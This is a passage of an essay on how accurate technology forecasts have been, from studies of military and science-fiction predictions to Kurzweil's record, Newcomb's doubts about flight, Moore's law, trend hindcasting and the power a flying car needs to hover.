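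Some of the rules made success easier. A technology counted if a working system had passed its tests, if anyone offered it for sale, or if any country used it, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to assess. But they made success harder by removing the forecasters' hedges, so a statement that something might be possible if research went well became a statement that it would be available by 2020. They did not count the important technologies that all five sources missed, and they consider this a more serious limitation than any problem with the grading.

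Their 76 per cent is one of three figures they give. The rate is 81 per cent if every forecast with a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, and 89 per cent if a forecast only needs to have pointed towards a line of research that still looks promising. In a later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy at 76 per cent or better, "depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

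The 37 per cent figure very probably comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Karnofsky took both papers from a survey by Muehlhauser that lists four such studies, and the other three have rates of 76, 72 and about 45 per cent. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues found that 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer-range ones did. Those rates are consistent with 37 per cent overall if long-range forecasts made up a small part of the sample.

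The two studies measured different things, so their results are not directly comparable. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close to the predicted date, within 30 per cent of the forecast's time horizon. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. If the event came in 1995, the forecast failed for being too pessimistic. Kott and Perconti would have counted that forecast as a success, since they asked only whether the technology existed by the deadline. Fye and colleagues also excluded forecasts that looked more than twenty years ahead, so their 14 per cent figure does not apply to the horizons that Kott and Perconti studied.

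Fye and colleagues also found a difference between predicting whether an event will happen and predicting when. Expert forecasts had the most events that eventually happened, while forecasts from quantitative methods were the most accurate about dates. Predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late. Like Albright, and like Kott and Perconti, they found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most others, but their data did not explain why.

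Open Philanthropy later paid for a follow-up on long-range forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome, on subjects from space technology to population. She could establish what had happened for 435 of them. She left out the rest because the evidence was too thin or she ran out of time, so the forecasts she checked may not have been typical. Among those she checked, forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts for ten.

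Mullins also recorded separately whether an event had happened at all and whether it had happened on time. In her example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because people had built some by then, but a forecast that they would be common by 2010 did not. Pinker's "jet-pack commuting", if it is a forecast at all, is about common use, and a scorer using Kott and Perconti's rules would have to decide whether to grade existence or common use before giving it a 0 or a 1.

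### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted to test the predictions of people who had thought about the future but were not famous for having been right about it. He chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score their predictions. Arb left out their fiction and collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction, which contained hundreds of predictions. The scorers put each prediction in one of three categories: unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, and ambiguous or a near miss.

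Karnofsky set aside the middle category and looked at predictions about events at least thirty years away. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35 per cent of the time. He found Asimov's successes impressive, Clarke's less so, and many of Heinlein's either obvious or hard to interpret.

Readers soon disputed individual scores. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, one reader objected that Arb had marked as wrong Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years. Arb had assumed that Heinlein meant travel for the general public. Its data collector replied that the preceding lines are about a frail elderly aunt retiring to the Moon, and the reader agreed that this made a difference. The same reader rightly objected to another score. Arb had given Heinlein credit for predicting that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would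 control all aircraft, apparently because autopilots exist. The data collector changed the score to "ambiguous", but the reader still thought the prediction was clearly wrong.

None of these corrections changes the totals much, but they show how much a single score depends on interpretation. Another commenter suggested that science-fiction authors whose futures soon look ridiculous may be less likely to become classics, in which case the "Big Three" would be better forecasters than the average author of their time. This could bias the sample even though Karnofsky avoided choosing them for their predictions.

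Language models can now do some of the work of finding and scoring predictions. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, gave one Asimov newspaper article to two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, and asked for a list of predictions with scores. The models found 15 predictions, and Arb had found 14. Ten were on both lists, and seven of those received the same score. The models generally scored more harshly than Arb. The agreement is decent for a first attempt, but it is not an independent check on Arb's scores, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions several times to bring the models' scores closer to Arb's. GPT-4o also found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article on different runs.

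### Much lower scores for professional futurists

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded a different group, people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check. Kurzweil was right 7 per cent of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent, and the business author Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Luu graded a 1997 book by Kaku from the beginning to somewhere in the middle, to avoid picking out the worst parts. Others on the list, such as Alvin Toffler, made predictions that were too vague to score.

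Luu's rules explain part of the gap between these figures and Arb's. He graded predictions as written and counted a near miss as a miss. He refused to grade a statement that something "may" happen, since it cannot turn out false. One passage that Arb had marked as unambiguously right said that society "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity. Luu also declined to grade some predictions that an existing trend would continue to grow, though Arb had counted them as successes.

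The same set of predictions can have very different success rates depending on how they are graded. Suppose a writer made a hundred predictions, of which 30 look right, 30 look wrong, 20 are near misses and 20 are too vague to call. Leaving out the last two groups, as Karnofsky did, gives 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent. Counting the near misses as wrong gives 30 out of 80, or about 38 per cent. If ten of the 30 successes said only that something "may" happen, a strict grader would also leave those out, which gives 20 out of 70, or about 29 per cent.

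Stricter scoring can plausibly lower 50 per cent to 29, but hardly to 7. Luu himself accepts that the three science-fiction writers would still score well above his futurists under a stricter count. Some of the remaining difference probably arises because undated predictions cannot be wrong about timing. Arb found that the writers almost never said by what year a technology would reach a given level, while Kurzweil often did. The futurists on Luu's list also tended to predict many sweeping changes at once.

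For contrast, Luu also looked at people he remembered as good predictors. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, got about half of nine predictions right, most of which looked five to ten years ahead. Luu attributes the better record of these predictors to detailed knowledge of the subject, which seems to conflict with Wise's finding that expertise hardly helped. Wise's evidence is stronger, because Luu chose his good predictors from memory after they had succeeded, a problem he acknowledges.

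### Kurzweil's 86 per cent

Kurzweil has claimed an accuracy rate of 86 per cent for 147 of his predictions. He counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu checked a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's associates had cited in support of the claim, and found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could grade were correct.

In a separate scoring, the researcher Stuart Armstrong organised volunteers from the forum LessWrong to grade the predictions for 2009 and 2019 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They rated the 105 predictions for 2019 from 1 ("true") through 3 ("cannot decide") to 5 ("false"), and about 12 per cent of all the ratings were "true". Karnofsky took this as the share of predictions that came true. Luu objected that the volunteers chose which predictions to rate, so predictions with more ratings counted for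 more. He instead averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three averaged closer to "true" than to "weakly true".

| Scoring of Kurzweil | Predictions | What counted as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own claim | 147 | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| His own claim, without the near misses | 147 | Correct | 78% |
| LessWrong volunteers, all ratings pooled | 105, for 2019 | A rating of "true" | 12% |
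| Luu | 59, from Wikipedia | Correct as written | 7% |
| LessWrong volunteers, averaged by Luu | 105, for 2019 | Average rating below 1.5 | 3% |

Luu's objection to the pooled figure is sound, but his own averaging method makes it hard for a prediction to count as true. If four volunteers call a prediction true and a fifth calls it false, the average is 1.8, and the prediction no longer counts as true. Only 32 of the 105 predictions count as false by the same method, so most fall in between. The 3 per cent is best taken as a lower limit.

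However, no reasonable method produces 86 per cent from these data. Near misses account for only 8 points of Kurzweil's figure, so the rest of the gap must come from which predictions he counted and how generously he graded them. Luu marked wrong a prediction that robotic legs would allow paraplegics to walk by the early 2000s. Luu thought a prototype might have existed, but did not consider that enough. Kott and Perconti might have graded it differently, because they accepted experimental use as a success.

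Forecasters who grade themselves often give themselves good marks. In *How accurate are your forecasts*, Hines (2009) assessed predictions from a 1997 book he had helped write about the world of 2025. He later put his group's accuracy at about 67 per cent. Another futurist gave himself five out of ten, but most readers who discussed his list online gave him zero or one. Yegge, by contrast, thought others had graded him too kindly.

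Luu traces many of Kurzweil's misses to his assumption that nearly everything he studied would grow exponentially. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. These misses should reduce confidence in his date for a singularity, because he reached it by the same method.

### How hard the forecasts were

Even an undisputed hit rate would not show whether a forecaster was any good. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of the public bets he has settled. He mostly waited for others to say something extreme and then bet against them, once at odds of a hundred to one in favour of his side. This strategy takes judgment, but it would never have led him to predict a large change before it was already likely.

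What matters is how a hit rate compares with the rate one would have expected beforehand. Suppose that well-informed people at the time would have given a set of $n$ forecasts the probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_n$. They would have expected

$$q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n$$

of them to come true. If those probabilities averaged 20 per cent, a forecaster with 50 successes in a hundred knew something that other people didn't. If they averaged 80 per cent, the same 50 successes would be a poor result. For Kahn and Wiener's list nobody collected such probabilities in 1967, and Muehlhauser names this as the first reason why it is hard to say how good 45 per cent is.

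Some forecasts can be compared with random guessing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts political questions with a fixed set of answers, for instance whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, where a random guess would be right a third of the time. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which forecasters said that nine developments would happen by 2011 and nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions, or 72 per cent, were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5 per cent of the time, so the result is probably more than luck, though 18 predictions is a small sample.

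A forecast such as "human hibernation by 2000" has no comparable rate of coming true by chance. Mullins compared the forecasts she studied with uninformed guesses and found that every forecasting method did better than guessing. But Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, did not find her model of a guess convincing, even though his employer had commissioned the study. He looked for a large evaluation of varied long-range forecasts with precise wording, stated probabilities and a usable baseline, but found none.

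Futurists' forecasts can also be compared with what educated people believed at the time. *Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression, and only an impression, that educated people nearly always greatly underestimated what would become feasible. If that is right, futurists with mediocre hit rates may still have judged feasibility better than their critics did.

Arb tried to account for difficulty by rating each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 ("prescient", with no trend to go on). Among Asimov's long-range predictions that passed Karnofsky's strictest test of difficulty, only one was clearly wrong. That would be remarkable if the ratings were reliable, but they were made after the events. Raters who knew that a prediction had failed may have found it hard to call it "prescient", a word for predictions that came true. Hindsight can also make a success look easier than it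 was.

Luu's impression of Kurzweil was the reverse. The predictions that came true tended to be dull, such as that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019 or that no giant economic collapse would stop growth, and the spectacular ones failed. This matters for the track-record argument because a singularity is a spectacular prediction. Suppose a futurist made 40 safe predictions, of which 7 came true, and 22 bold ones, of which none did. His overall hit rate is 7 out of 62, or 11 per cent, but Laplace's rule, applied to the bold predictions alone, gives the next bold one a chance of 1 in 24, or about 4 per cent. A sceptic could fairly prefer the lower number if whoever sorted the predictions into safe and bold didn't know which had come true.

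## Forecasts that were fulfilled

Luu found that Kurzweil's spectacular predictions failed while his dull ones came true. Other people have made spectacular predictions that came true, and many of the original texts survive. People remember these predictions because they came true, so these cases can't show how often forecasts succeed, any more than Pinker's list can. But they show that imagined technologies are sometimes built, including some that leading experts had just dismissed.

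### Watkins, Clarke and Asimov

In December 1900 the Ladies' Home Journal printed a page of forecasts for the next hundred years by John Elfreth Watkins Jr., an American journalist. Watkins said he had asked leading men of science and learning what to expect in their fields. He predicted that a husband in the middle of the Atlantic would talk by wireless telephone to his wife in Chicago, and that calls to China would go through without an operator. Cameras "connected electrically with screens" thousands of miles away would show events with sound. Newspapers would print photographs of a battle in China an hour after it happened, and doctors would watch a heart beating inside a living chest.

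On the same page, Watkins predicted that the letters C, X and Q would disappear from the everyday alphabet, mosquitoes and house-flies would be practically extinct, peas would be as large as beets, and pneumatic tubes would deliver parcels to every home. Some of his forecasts were half right. He expected aircraft to serve as warships and to photograph the enemy from above, but not to compete with ships and surface vehicles for passengers or freight. He expected people to stop heating and cooking with coal, but thought rivers and tides would supply the electricity to replace it.

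Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 forecast in Wireless World was narrower and much more detailed. Satellites take longer to circle the earth in larger orbits, and at a radius of 42,000 kilometres they take 24 hours. A satellite in an orbit of that radius above the equator keeps pace with the turning earth and stays over one spot. Clarke proposed three relay stations in this orbit, spaced around the earth, to carry telephone, radio and television signals across the whole globe. He calculated that a transmitter of about 1.2 kilowatts could broadcast to the half of the earth below it, and that sunlight could supply the power.

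Clarke's essential idea was right. In a later essay on American Heritage's site, he wrote that it was first realized in December 1958, and in 1964 Syncom 3 became the first satellite to hold the fixed position he had described. But the stations he proposed had crews, with living quarters, laboratories and a regular supply service by rocket. He suggested powering them with a steam engine heated by mirrors, though he added that photoelectric devices might do the job more directly. The article's worst forecast was that atomic-powered rockets were unlikely to be as much as twenty years away. According to Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke*, he wrote the paper in late June and sent it to the magazine on 13 August, a week after the bombing of Hiroshima, so the passage on atomic rockets was probably a late addition.

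After visiting the New York World's Fair, Isaac Asimov forecast life fifty years ahead in *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014* (Asimov, 1964), introducing his forecasts with "I don't know, but I can guess." He expected people to see as well as hear the person they telephoned, to read documents and books on the same screen, and to dial any place on earth directly by satellite. Robots would exist but would "neither be common nor very good". Designers would be putting great effort into self-driving vehicles, and only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. These forecasts describe 2014 fairly well.

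He also expected moon colonies, underground suburbs, cars that float on jets of air, and household appliances that run on radioactive batteries. He thought fission plants would supply well over half of humanity's power. He predicted "a good beginning" in colonizing the continental shelves in 2014, so one of Pinker's failed futures appears in the same short essay as the video call. He forecast a population of 6.5 billion, but the actual figure was about 7.3 billion. Extending the growth he reported, from 3 billion with a doubling every 40 years, would have given 7.1 billion.

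Scientific American (2014) judged that technology had been easier for Asimov to foresee than human nature. This fits Wise's finding that people predict technologies better than their effects, but there are exceptions. *Glimpses of the Future*, an 1888 book by the newspaper editor David Goodman Croly, made 53 definite predictions for readers to judge in 2000. *Welcome to the Future*, which grades nine futurists leniently, counts 40 of the 53 as correct. Many of the best concern society and politics, such as votes for women, socially respectable divorce, and a world war that Germany would start. Croly also wrongly expected the United States to conquer Canada and Mexico.

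### What the successes have in common

Kahn and Wiener's best-rated forecasts are a useful comparison because they come from a fixed list of a hundred, all of which Albright's judges graded. The top four, as Muehlhauser gives them, are cheap, high-capacity communication at every scale from local to worldwide, "pervasive business use of computers", direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, and multiple applications for lasers. The last item lists eight kinds of use, including power transmission, so the judges must have graded it somewhat leniently.

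All four had working forerunners in 1967. Lasers were seven years old, firms were already buying computers, and satellites were relaying television. Watkins noted that people were already telegraphing photographs over short distances, and Clarke started from the V2 rocket, which had flown. Most of the successful forecasts here extended working technology and did not require a discovery. Some failed forecasts also had forerunners, however. Asimov's floating cars extended the "aquafoil" boats he had seen at the fair, and Watkins's parcel tubes extended tubes already in use.

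Many of the successes also involve moving information. Watkins did well on telephones, pictures and broadcast music, but badly on tubes and on ships that would cross the Atlantic in two days. Albright and two other studies found the same pattern across all the forecasts they counted, which is stronger evidence than famous examples alone.

The successful forecasts also tend to be right about what a technology would do and less reliable about how. Clarke was right about the relay, for example, but he expected it to need a crew. Judging only by function, however, would make a great many fantasies count as forecasts. *Welcome to the Future* credits H. G. Wells with predicting the atomic bomb because he had imagined a "Permanent Death Gas" that killed people for miles around and ruined the land.

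### Flight and atomic energy

Experts have also declared technologies impossible or far off shortly before they were developed. The usual example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who used a track-record argument himself.

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb anticipated the reply that nothing was impossible because people had already seen many wonders. He answered that this inference was unsound "when applied to a wonder long sought and never found". A person in 1800 picturing the coming century, he wrote, would have imagined flying machines but not the railway, the steamship, the telegraph or the telephone. In his view, the inventions people had wanted for centuries were not the ones that arrived. This argument is close to the strong reading of Pinker's list, and Newcomb applied it to the aeroplane two years before the Wright brothers flew.

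He had a physical argument too. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold, but the wing area that supports it grows only fourfold. For machines of the same design and a length $L$,

$$\frac{\text{support}}{\text{weight}}\propto\frac{L^2}{L^3}=\frac{1}{L}.$$

Newcomb concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flying machine and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a man would require "some new metal or some new force".

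The scaling law is correct, but it only compares machines of the same design. In the chapter on flight in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, Newcomb conceded to Alexander Graham Bell that a designer could escape the law by changing the model. He also noted that a flat surface can carry any weight if it moves fast enough. The law therefore did not determine whether some design could carry a man at a practicable speed, and Newcomb settled that question largely by judgment. One of his reasons was that a pilot who slowed down to land would fall "a dead mass".

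Newcomb's most quoted sentence appears in that chapter, which he based mainly on an article of October 1903. In it he claims that nobody could combine "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" into a practicable machine for flying long distances, and that this had been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact. Today in Science History prints a slightly garbled version in which men "fly along distances". The word "known" is important because Newcomb did not rule out flight by undiscovered forces. The book calls that "not impossible" for the twentieth century, while Today in Science History quotes the 1903 article as calling it "quite likely".

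Newcomb's forecast was wrong even when quoted accurately. On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers flew a machine built from known materials (wood, cloth and wire) and powered by a known type of engine, the petrol engine. By 1905 they had flown 24 miles, so the forecast failed even if the longest flight on that first day, 852 feet, was too short to count as "long distances". *They Wouldn't Believe* attributes the public's disbelief in reports of the first flights partly to Newcomb's article.

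The other famous example from 1903 is weaker than people usually claim. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years* notes that the newspaper's editorial appeared 69 days before the first flight. The editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, mocked the aircraft of Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution, which had just crashed into the Potomac. Its figure of "from one million to ten million years" comes from comparing engineers with natural selection, which the writer supposed might need a thousand years to fit a bird with rudimentary wings for easy flight. The figure is sarcastic and hardly a calculated date. The editorial even says that Langley's machine probably ought to fly as well as a hawk, and attributes its failure to the difficulty of building it exactly to plan. But it seriously advised people to spend their effort more profitably elsewhere,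 which was bad advice so soon before the first flight.

Wilbur Wright made a similar mistake with better information than either of them. In a 1908 speech that *Overconfident Pessimism* quotes, he recalled telling his brother in 1901, two years before they flew, that "man would not fly for fifty years".

The physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy on 11 September 1933 also needs checking. *Overconfident Pessimism* gives the usual version, in which anyone who expects power from the transformation of atoms "is talking moonshine". A cable from London that week, in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), confirms the word "moonshine" but not the sentence. It reports him as saying that experiments had disproved the hope of releasing "the mighty energy of Nature" by splitting the atom. In a broadcast lecture he put the point more narrowly, saying that there was little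 prospect of a new source of power from "these processes". The processes he knew consisted of firing particles at nuclei, and almost all of the particles missed. On that he was right. Chemists and physicists discovered fission in uranium five years later, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942. (*Overconfident Pessimism* puts the first reactor 18 years after the speech, but that is when a reactor first generated electricity.)

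Rutherford was right about the methods he was considering, but wrong if he meant that no others would appear. Newcomb was wrong even about the methods he was considering. Knowing the existing methods is enough to judge that they cannot do something, but claiming that nobody will ever do it requires either a proof from physical law or knowledge of every method that might yet be invented.

*Overconfident Pessimism* argues that a scientist who says technology is very hard to predict should not be confident that a particular invention is more than fifty years away, because that is also a prediction. The argument is good, but it supports wider uncertainty in both directions and gives no reason to expect the invention early. Commenters on the post objected that its examples looked hand-picked, and that confident pessimism is sometimes justified, as it is about perpetual motion. Newcomb had a better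 record than his forecast about the aeroplane suggests. He sided with the scientists who thought it absurd to try to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and he correctly doubted that the dirigible balloon would become an ordinary way to carry passengers and freight.

### Moore's forecast

*Overconfident Pessimism* also borrows a distinction between "insight" and "grind". An insight, such as the proof of a famous conjecture, is something nobody can schedule. Grind is the combined routine work of many engineers, which often advances at a steady rate. The paper's prime example of grind is Moore's law.

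In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to minimize the cost per component. If a chip has too few, the package dominates the cost, and if it has too many, defects become too common. The best number in 1965 was about 50, and it had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components by 1975. He based this on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He also expected home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", along with automatic controls for cars and personal portable communications equipment.

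The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports nine doublings over the ten years, whereas Moore had forecast ten. His forecast was too high by a factor of about two, or a year early. This is very accurate for a forecast of roughly thousandfold growth.

Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, then examined what had caused the growth since 1959, which was about 65,000-fold for the most complex circuits. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which multiply to 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines to keep getting finer. But designers had little wasted space left to remove, and he thought better designs could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to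 about two years by the end of the decade.

This correction matters more over longer periods. If complexity doubled every two years from 1975, it would grow 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty. Someone who had kept the old yearly doubling would have forecast millionfold growth in twenty years, about a thousand times too high. The 1965 article had extrapolated from past growth, which did not show when the rate would slow.

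Moore's law may also have come true partly because chip makers planned around the expected rate and tried to meet it. The abstract to a 2006 reprint of Moore's article calls it a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If so, the forecast was still fulfilled, but one can infer less from it about trends that no industry has adopted as a target.

### Testing trends on many technologies

Moore's law is famous because it held, so it can't show how reliable trends are in general. A better test is to forecast many technologies with the same method. Researchers do this by hindcasting. They pick a past year, make a forecast using only data available up to then, and compare it with what happened later. They repeat this for other starting years and technologies.

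Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), with cost and production records for 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. They compared six formulas. The generalized form of Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. With $t$ for time and $Q$ for total production so far, the two laws are

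$$C = C_0\,e^{-rt}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C = B\,Q^{-w}.$$

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. They did about equally well because production tended to grow exponentially. If $Q$ grows as $e^{gt}$, then $Q^{-w}$ falls as $e^{-wgt}$, and Wright's law becomes Moore's. Nagy and colleagues concluded that technological progress can be forecast, but that the error grows at an accelerating rate as the horizon lengthens.

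Farmer and François Lafond worked out how large the errors should be in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), with data on 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The forecaster estimates the average from the past $m$ years and extends it for $\tau$ years. If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation $K$, the variance of the forecast error is

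$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from estimating the trend from only $m$ years of data, and it dominates at long horizons. Farmer and Lafond also let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, which makes the errors larger. After they rescaled the hindcast errors, those of very different technologies at different horizons followed nearly the same distribution.

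The simple version is enough to show how a long horizon affects a forecast. Suppose the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, or about 10 per cent. An error of one standard deviation then puts the forecast too high or too low by these factors:

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 years | Trend estimated from 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
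| 20 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 6.7 | 3.0 |

Kurzweil's 2005 book looked forty years ahead, to 2045. For something that doubles every two years, an error of a factor of three is a little over three years of progress. On these assumptions, a long extrapolation is much better than a guess. But the model assumes a constant average rate of improvement, and a change in that rate like the one Moore predicted in 1975 would add an error far larger than any in the table.

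These studies also have a selection effect. Researchers can test a trend only on technologies with years of recorded costs, which leaves out inventions that never reached the market. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies with a clear record of improvement. Their results therefore apply to things that people already make and sell, such as solar panels, and not to things like domed cities, which have no cost data to extrapolate.

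A later study by Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues, *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (2021), compared trend formulas with expert judgment by checking past forecasts for six energy technologies against 2019 costs. The formulas did better overall, but both methods underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. This result counts against the view that technology forecasts are always too optimistic, though the sample is narrow because it covers only six technologies in one industry, many of them with strong government support.

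### From a quantity to its uses

Even a perfect trend forecast predicts only a quantity. Moore's curve gave the number of components on a chip, and his expectation of home computers was a separate judgment about what people would do with cheap components. Clarke was right about the orbit and right that little power would be enough, but he misjudged what this would mean for ground networks. He concluded that long-distance relay chains on the ground were hardly worth building, and that even local television networks might last only 20 to 30 years. Ground networks lasted much longer, and undersea cables now carry most intercontinental data.

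Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity also combines a trend in computing, which hindcasts can test at least indirectly, with the claim that enough computing will produce minds far beyond human ability and that people will merge with them. Curves of cost or chip density do not measure either outcome.

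## Why flying cars, underwater cities and the rest did not arrive

Engineers got further with the technologies on Pinker's list than it suggests. Pilots have flown jet packs and aircraft that double as cars, divers have lived on the seabed for weeks, and the tallest building in the world is a little over half a mile high. Only the nuclear-powered car never got past a scale model. The question for most of the list is therefore why something people could build in some form never became part of ordinary life. The reasons vary, and those that stopped underwater cities may not apply to computing.

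### Flying cars and the power needed to hover

Flying cars have been predicted, imagined and built. Henry Ford said in 1940 that "a combination airplane and motorcar is coming", but gave no date. In 1951 Popular Mechanics promised its readers a two-seat personal helicopter "small enough to land on your lawn" (quoted by Turchin in *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future*). Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts for the year 2000 included personal flying platforms, as the economist John Kay noticed when he came across an old copy of them around 1999.

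The American engineer Moulton Taylor built a flying car called the Aerocar, which US authorities certified in 1956. It was a small plane that towed its own folded wings along the road. A manufacturer offered to mass-produce it if Taylor could find 500 buyers. He found about half that many, and built only about six cars.

The Aerocar needed a runway. A flying car that takes off from a driveway has to hover, which it does by pushing air downwards. Suppose its rotors have a total area $A$ and the air, of density $\rho$, passes through them at speed $v$. In the ideal case the air ends up moving at $2v$ below the craft. The mass of air moved each second is $\rho A v$, so the thrust is $T = \rho A v \times 2v = 2\rho A v^2$. The power is thrust times the speed of the air at the rotors:

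$$P = Tv = \frac{T^{1.5}}{\sqrt{2\rho A}}.$$

A 1,000 kg flying car needs 9,810 newtons of thrust to hover. If its rotors cover 10 m², which is more than the footprint of a family car, air at sea-level density (1.225 kg/m³) passes through them at 20 metres per second, and hovering takes about 196 kW. An ordinary car at cruising speed needs roughly 15 to 20 kW, about a tenth as much.

Real rotors waste perhaps a quarter of the power they receive, which raises the power needed to about 260 kW. Hovering for twenty minutes would use 87 kWh. A battery storing 0.2 kWh per kilogram would need to weigh about 435 kg, nearly half the weight of the whole craft. The air below the craft would reach 40 metres per second, or 144 km/h, which is above hurricane strength and a serious problem on a residential street. Better motors would not solve these problems, which only a lighter craft or a larger rotor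 can reduce. Quadrupling the rotor area only halves the power needed.

Flying cars are still possible, since helicopters hover every day. Wings also greatly reduce the power needed once the craft is moving. With wings that give ten times as much lift as drag, the same 1,000 kg machine needs about 49 kW at 180 km/h, before propeller losses. That is only about 50% more energy per kilometre than a car uses on a motorway. Many designers of electric air taxis therefore combine rotors for take-off with wings for the journey.

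### Flying cars in late 2026

The machine closest to the flying car of old forecasts is the Land Aircraft Carrier, a six-wheeled truck with a two-seat electric aircraft folded into the back. Aridge, a company spun off from the Chinese car maker Xpeng, builds it. Adorno (2026), in *This Chinese Company Just Took A Big Step Towards Flying Cars*, describes a demonstration he attended in Guangzhou in late November at Xpeng's invitation, where a pilot flew the aircraft for about five minutes. The battery limits a flight to 20 minutes, and the truck can then recharge it in about half an hour. Aridge designed the aircraft to climb to 8,200 feet, but Chinese rules currently keep it below 394 feet.

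Aridge's dates have slipped. A company announcement, AI Online's *XPENG AEROHT Achieves Major Milestones with First Middle East Public Manned Flight* (2025), said that the vehicle was already "in mass production" and that customer deliveries were due to begin in 2026. Adorno puts the start of mass production in 2027. In Khaleej Times' *Flying cars in UAE in 2027?* (2026), Aridge's chief financial officer says that the aircraft still lacks its final Chinese type certificate, which approves its design. He hopes to deliver to customers in the United Arab Emirates in late 2027 or early 2028, depending on how soon the authorities there write rules for flying it. UA.News' *Xpeng Aeroht delivers first X3-F aircraft to UAE* reports that the aircraft Aridge handed over to the ruler of Ras Al Khaimah in October is a test vehicle.

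There is some demand. Khaleej Times' *UAE residents will soon be able to own a flying car* (2026) reports the company's claim of about 7,000 pre-orders worldwide, though these are not completed sales. Metbuat.az's *“Xpeng” uçan avtomobilini 300 min dollara satacaq*, which relays a Turkish magazine, gives a price of about $300,000. Buyers will have to drive to a designated flying area before they take off, so they will not be able to commute over traffic. The vehicle is a flying car only in a loose sense, because the part that flies cannot be driven on roads.

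Air taxis are more advanced, but they are late too. Joby Aviation, a Californian company founded in 2009, planned to carry its first American passengers before the end of 2026. In July, Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* reported that Joby had "a finite amount of work" left before official flight tests could begin. *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by November both Joby and its rival Archer had delayed their first passenger flights to 2027. Joby has given no date for its type certificate. Archer's pilots had yet to switch from vertical to winged flight in mid-air, the manoeuvre that makes such an aircraft economical.

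Certification is slow partly because these aircraft are new. They combine features of helicopters and aeroplanes, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had to define safety standards for them, as Gulf News' *Joby, Archer ramp up air taxi certification, production drive* explains. By 30 October, Joby had finished 83 per cent of its own work on the fourth of five stages and the FAA had finished 78 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat*. Most of Joby's revenue comes from Blade, a passenger service it bought that mainly uses ordinary helicopters. Blade carried more than 44,000 passengers in the third quarter.

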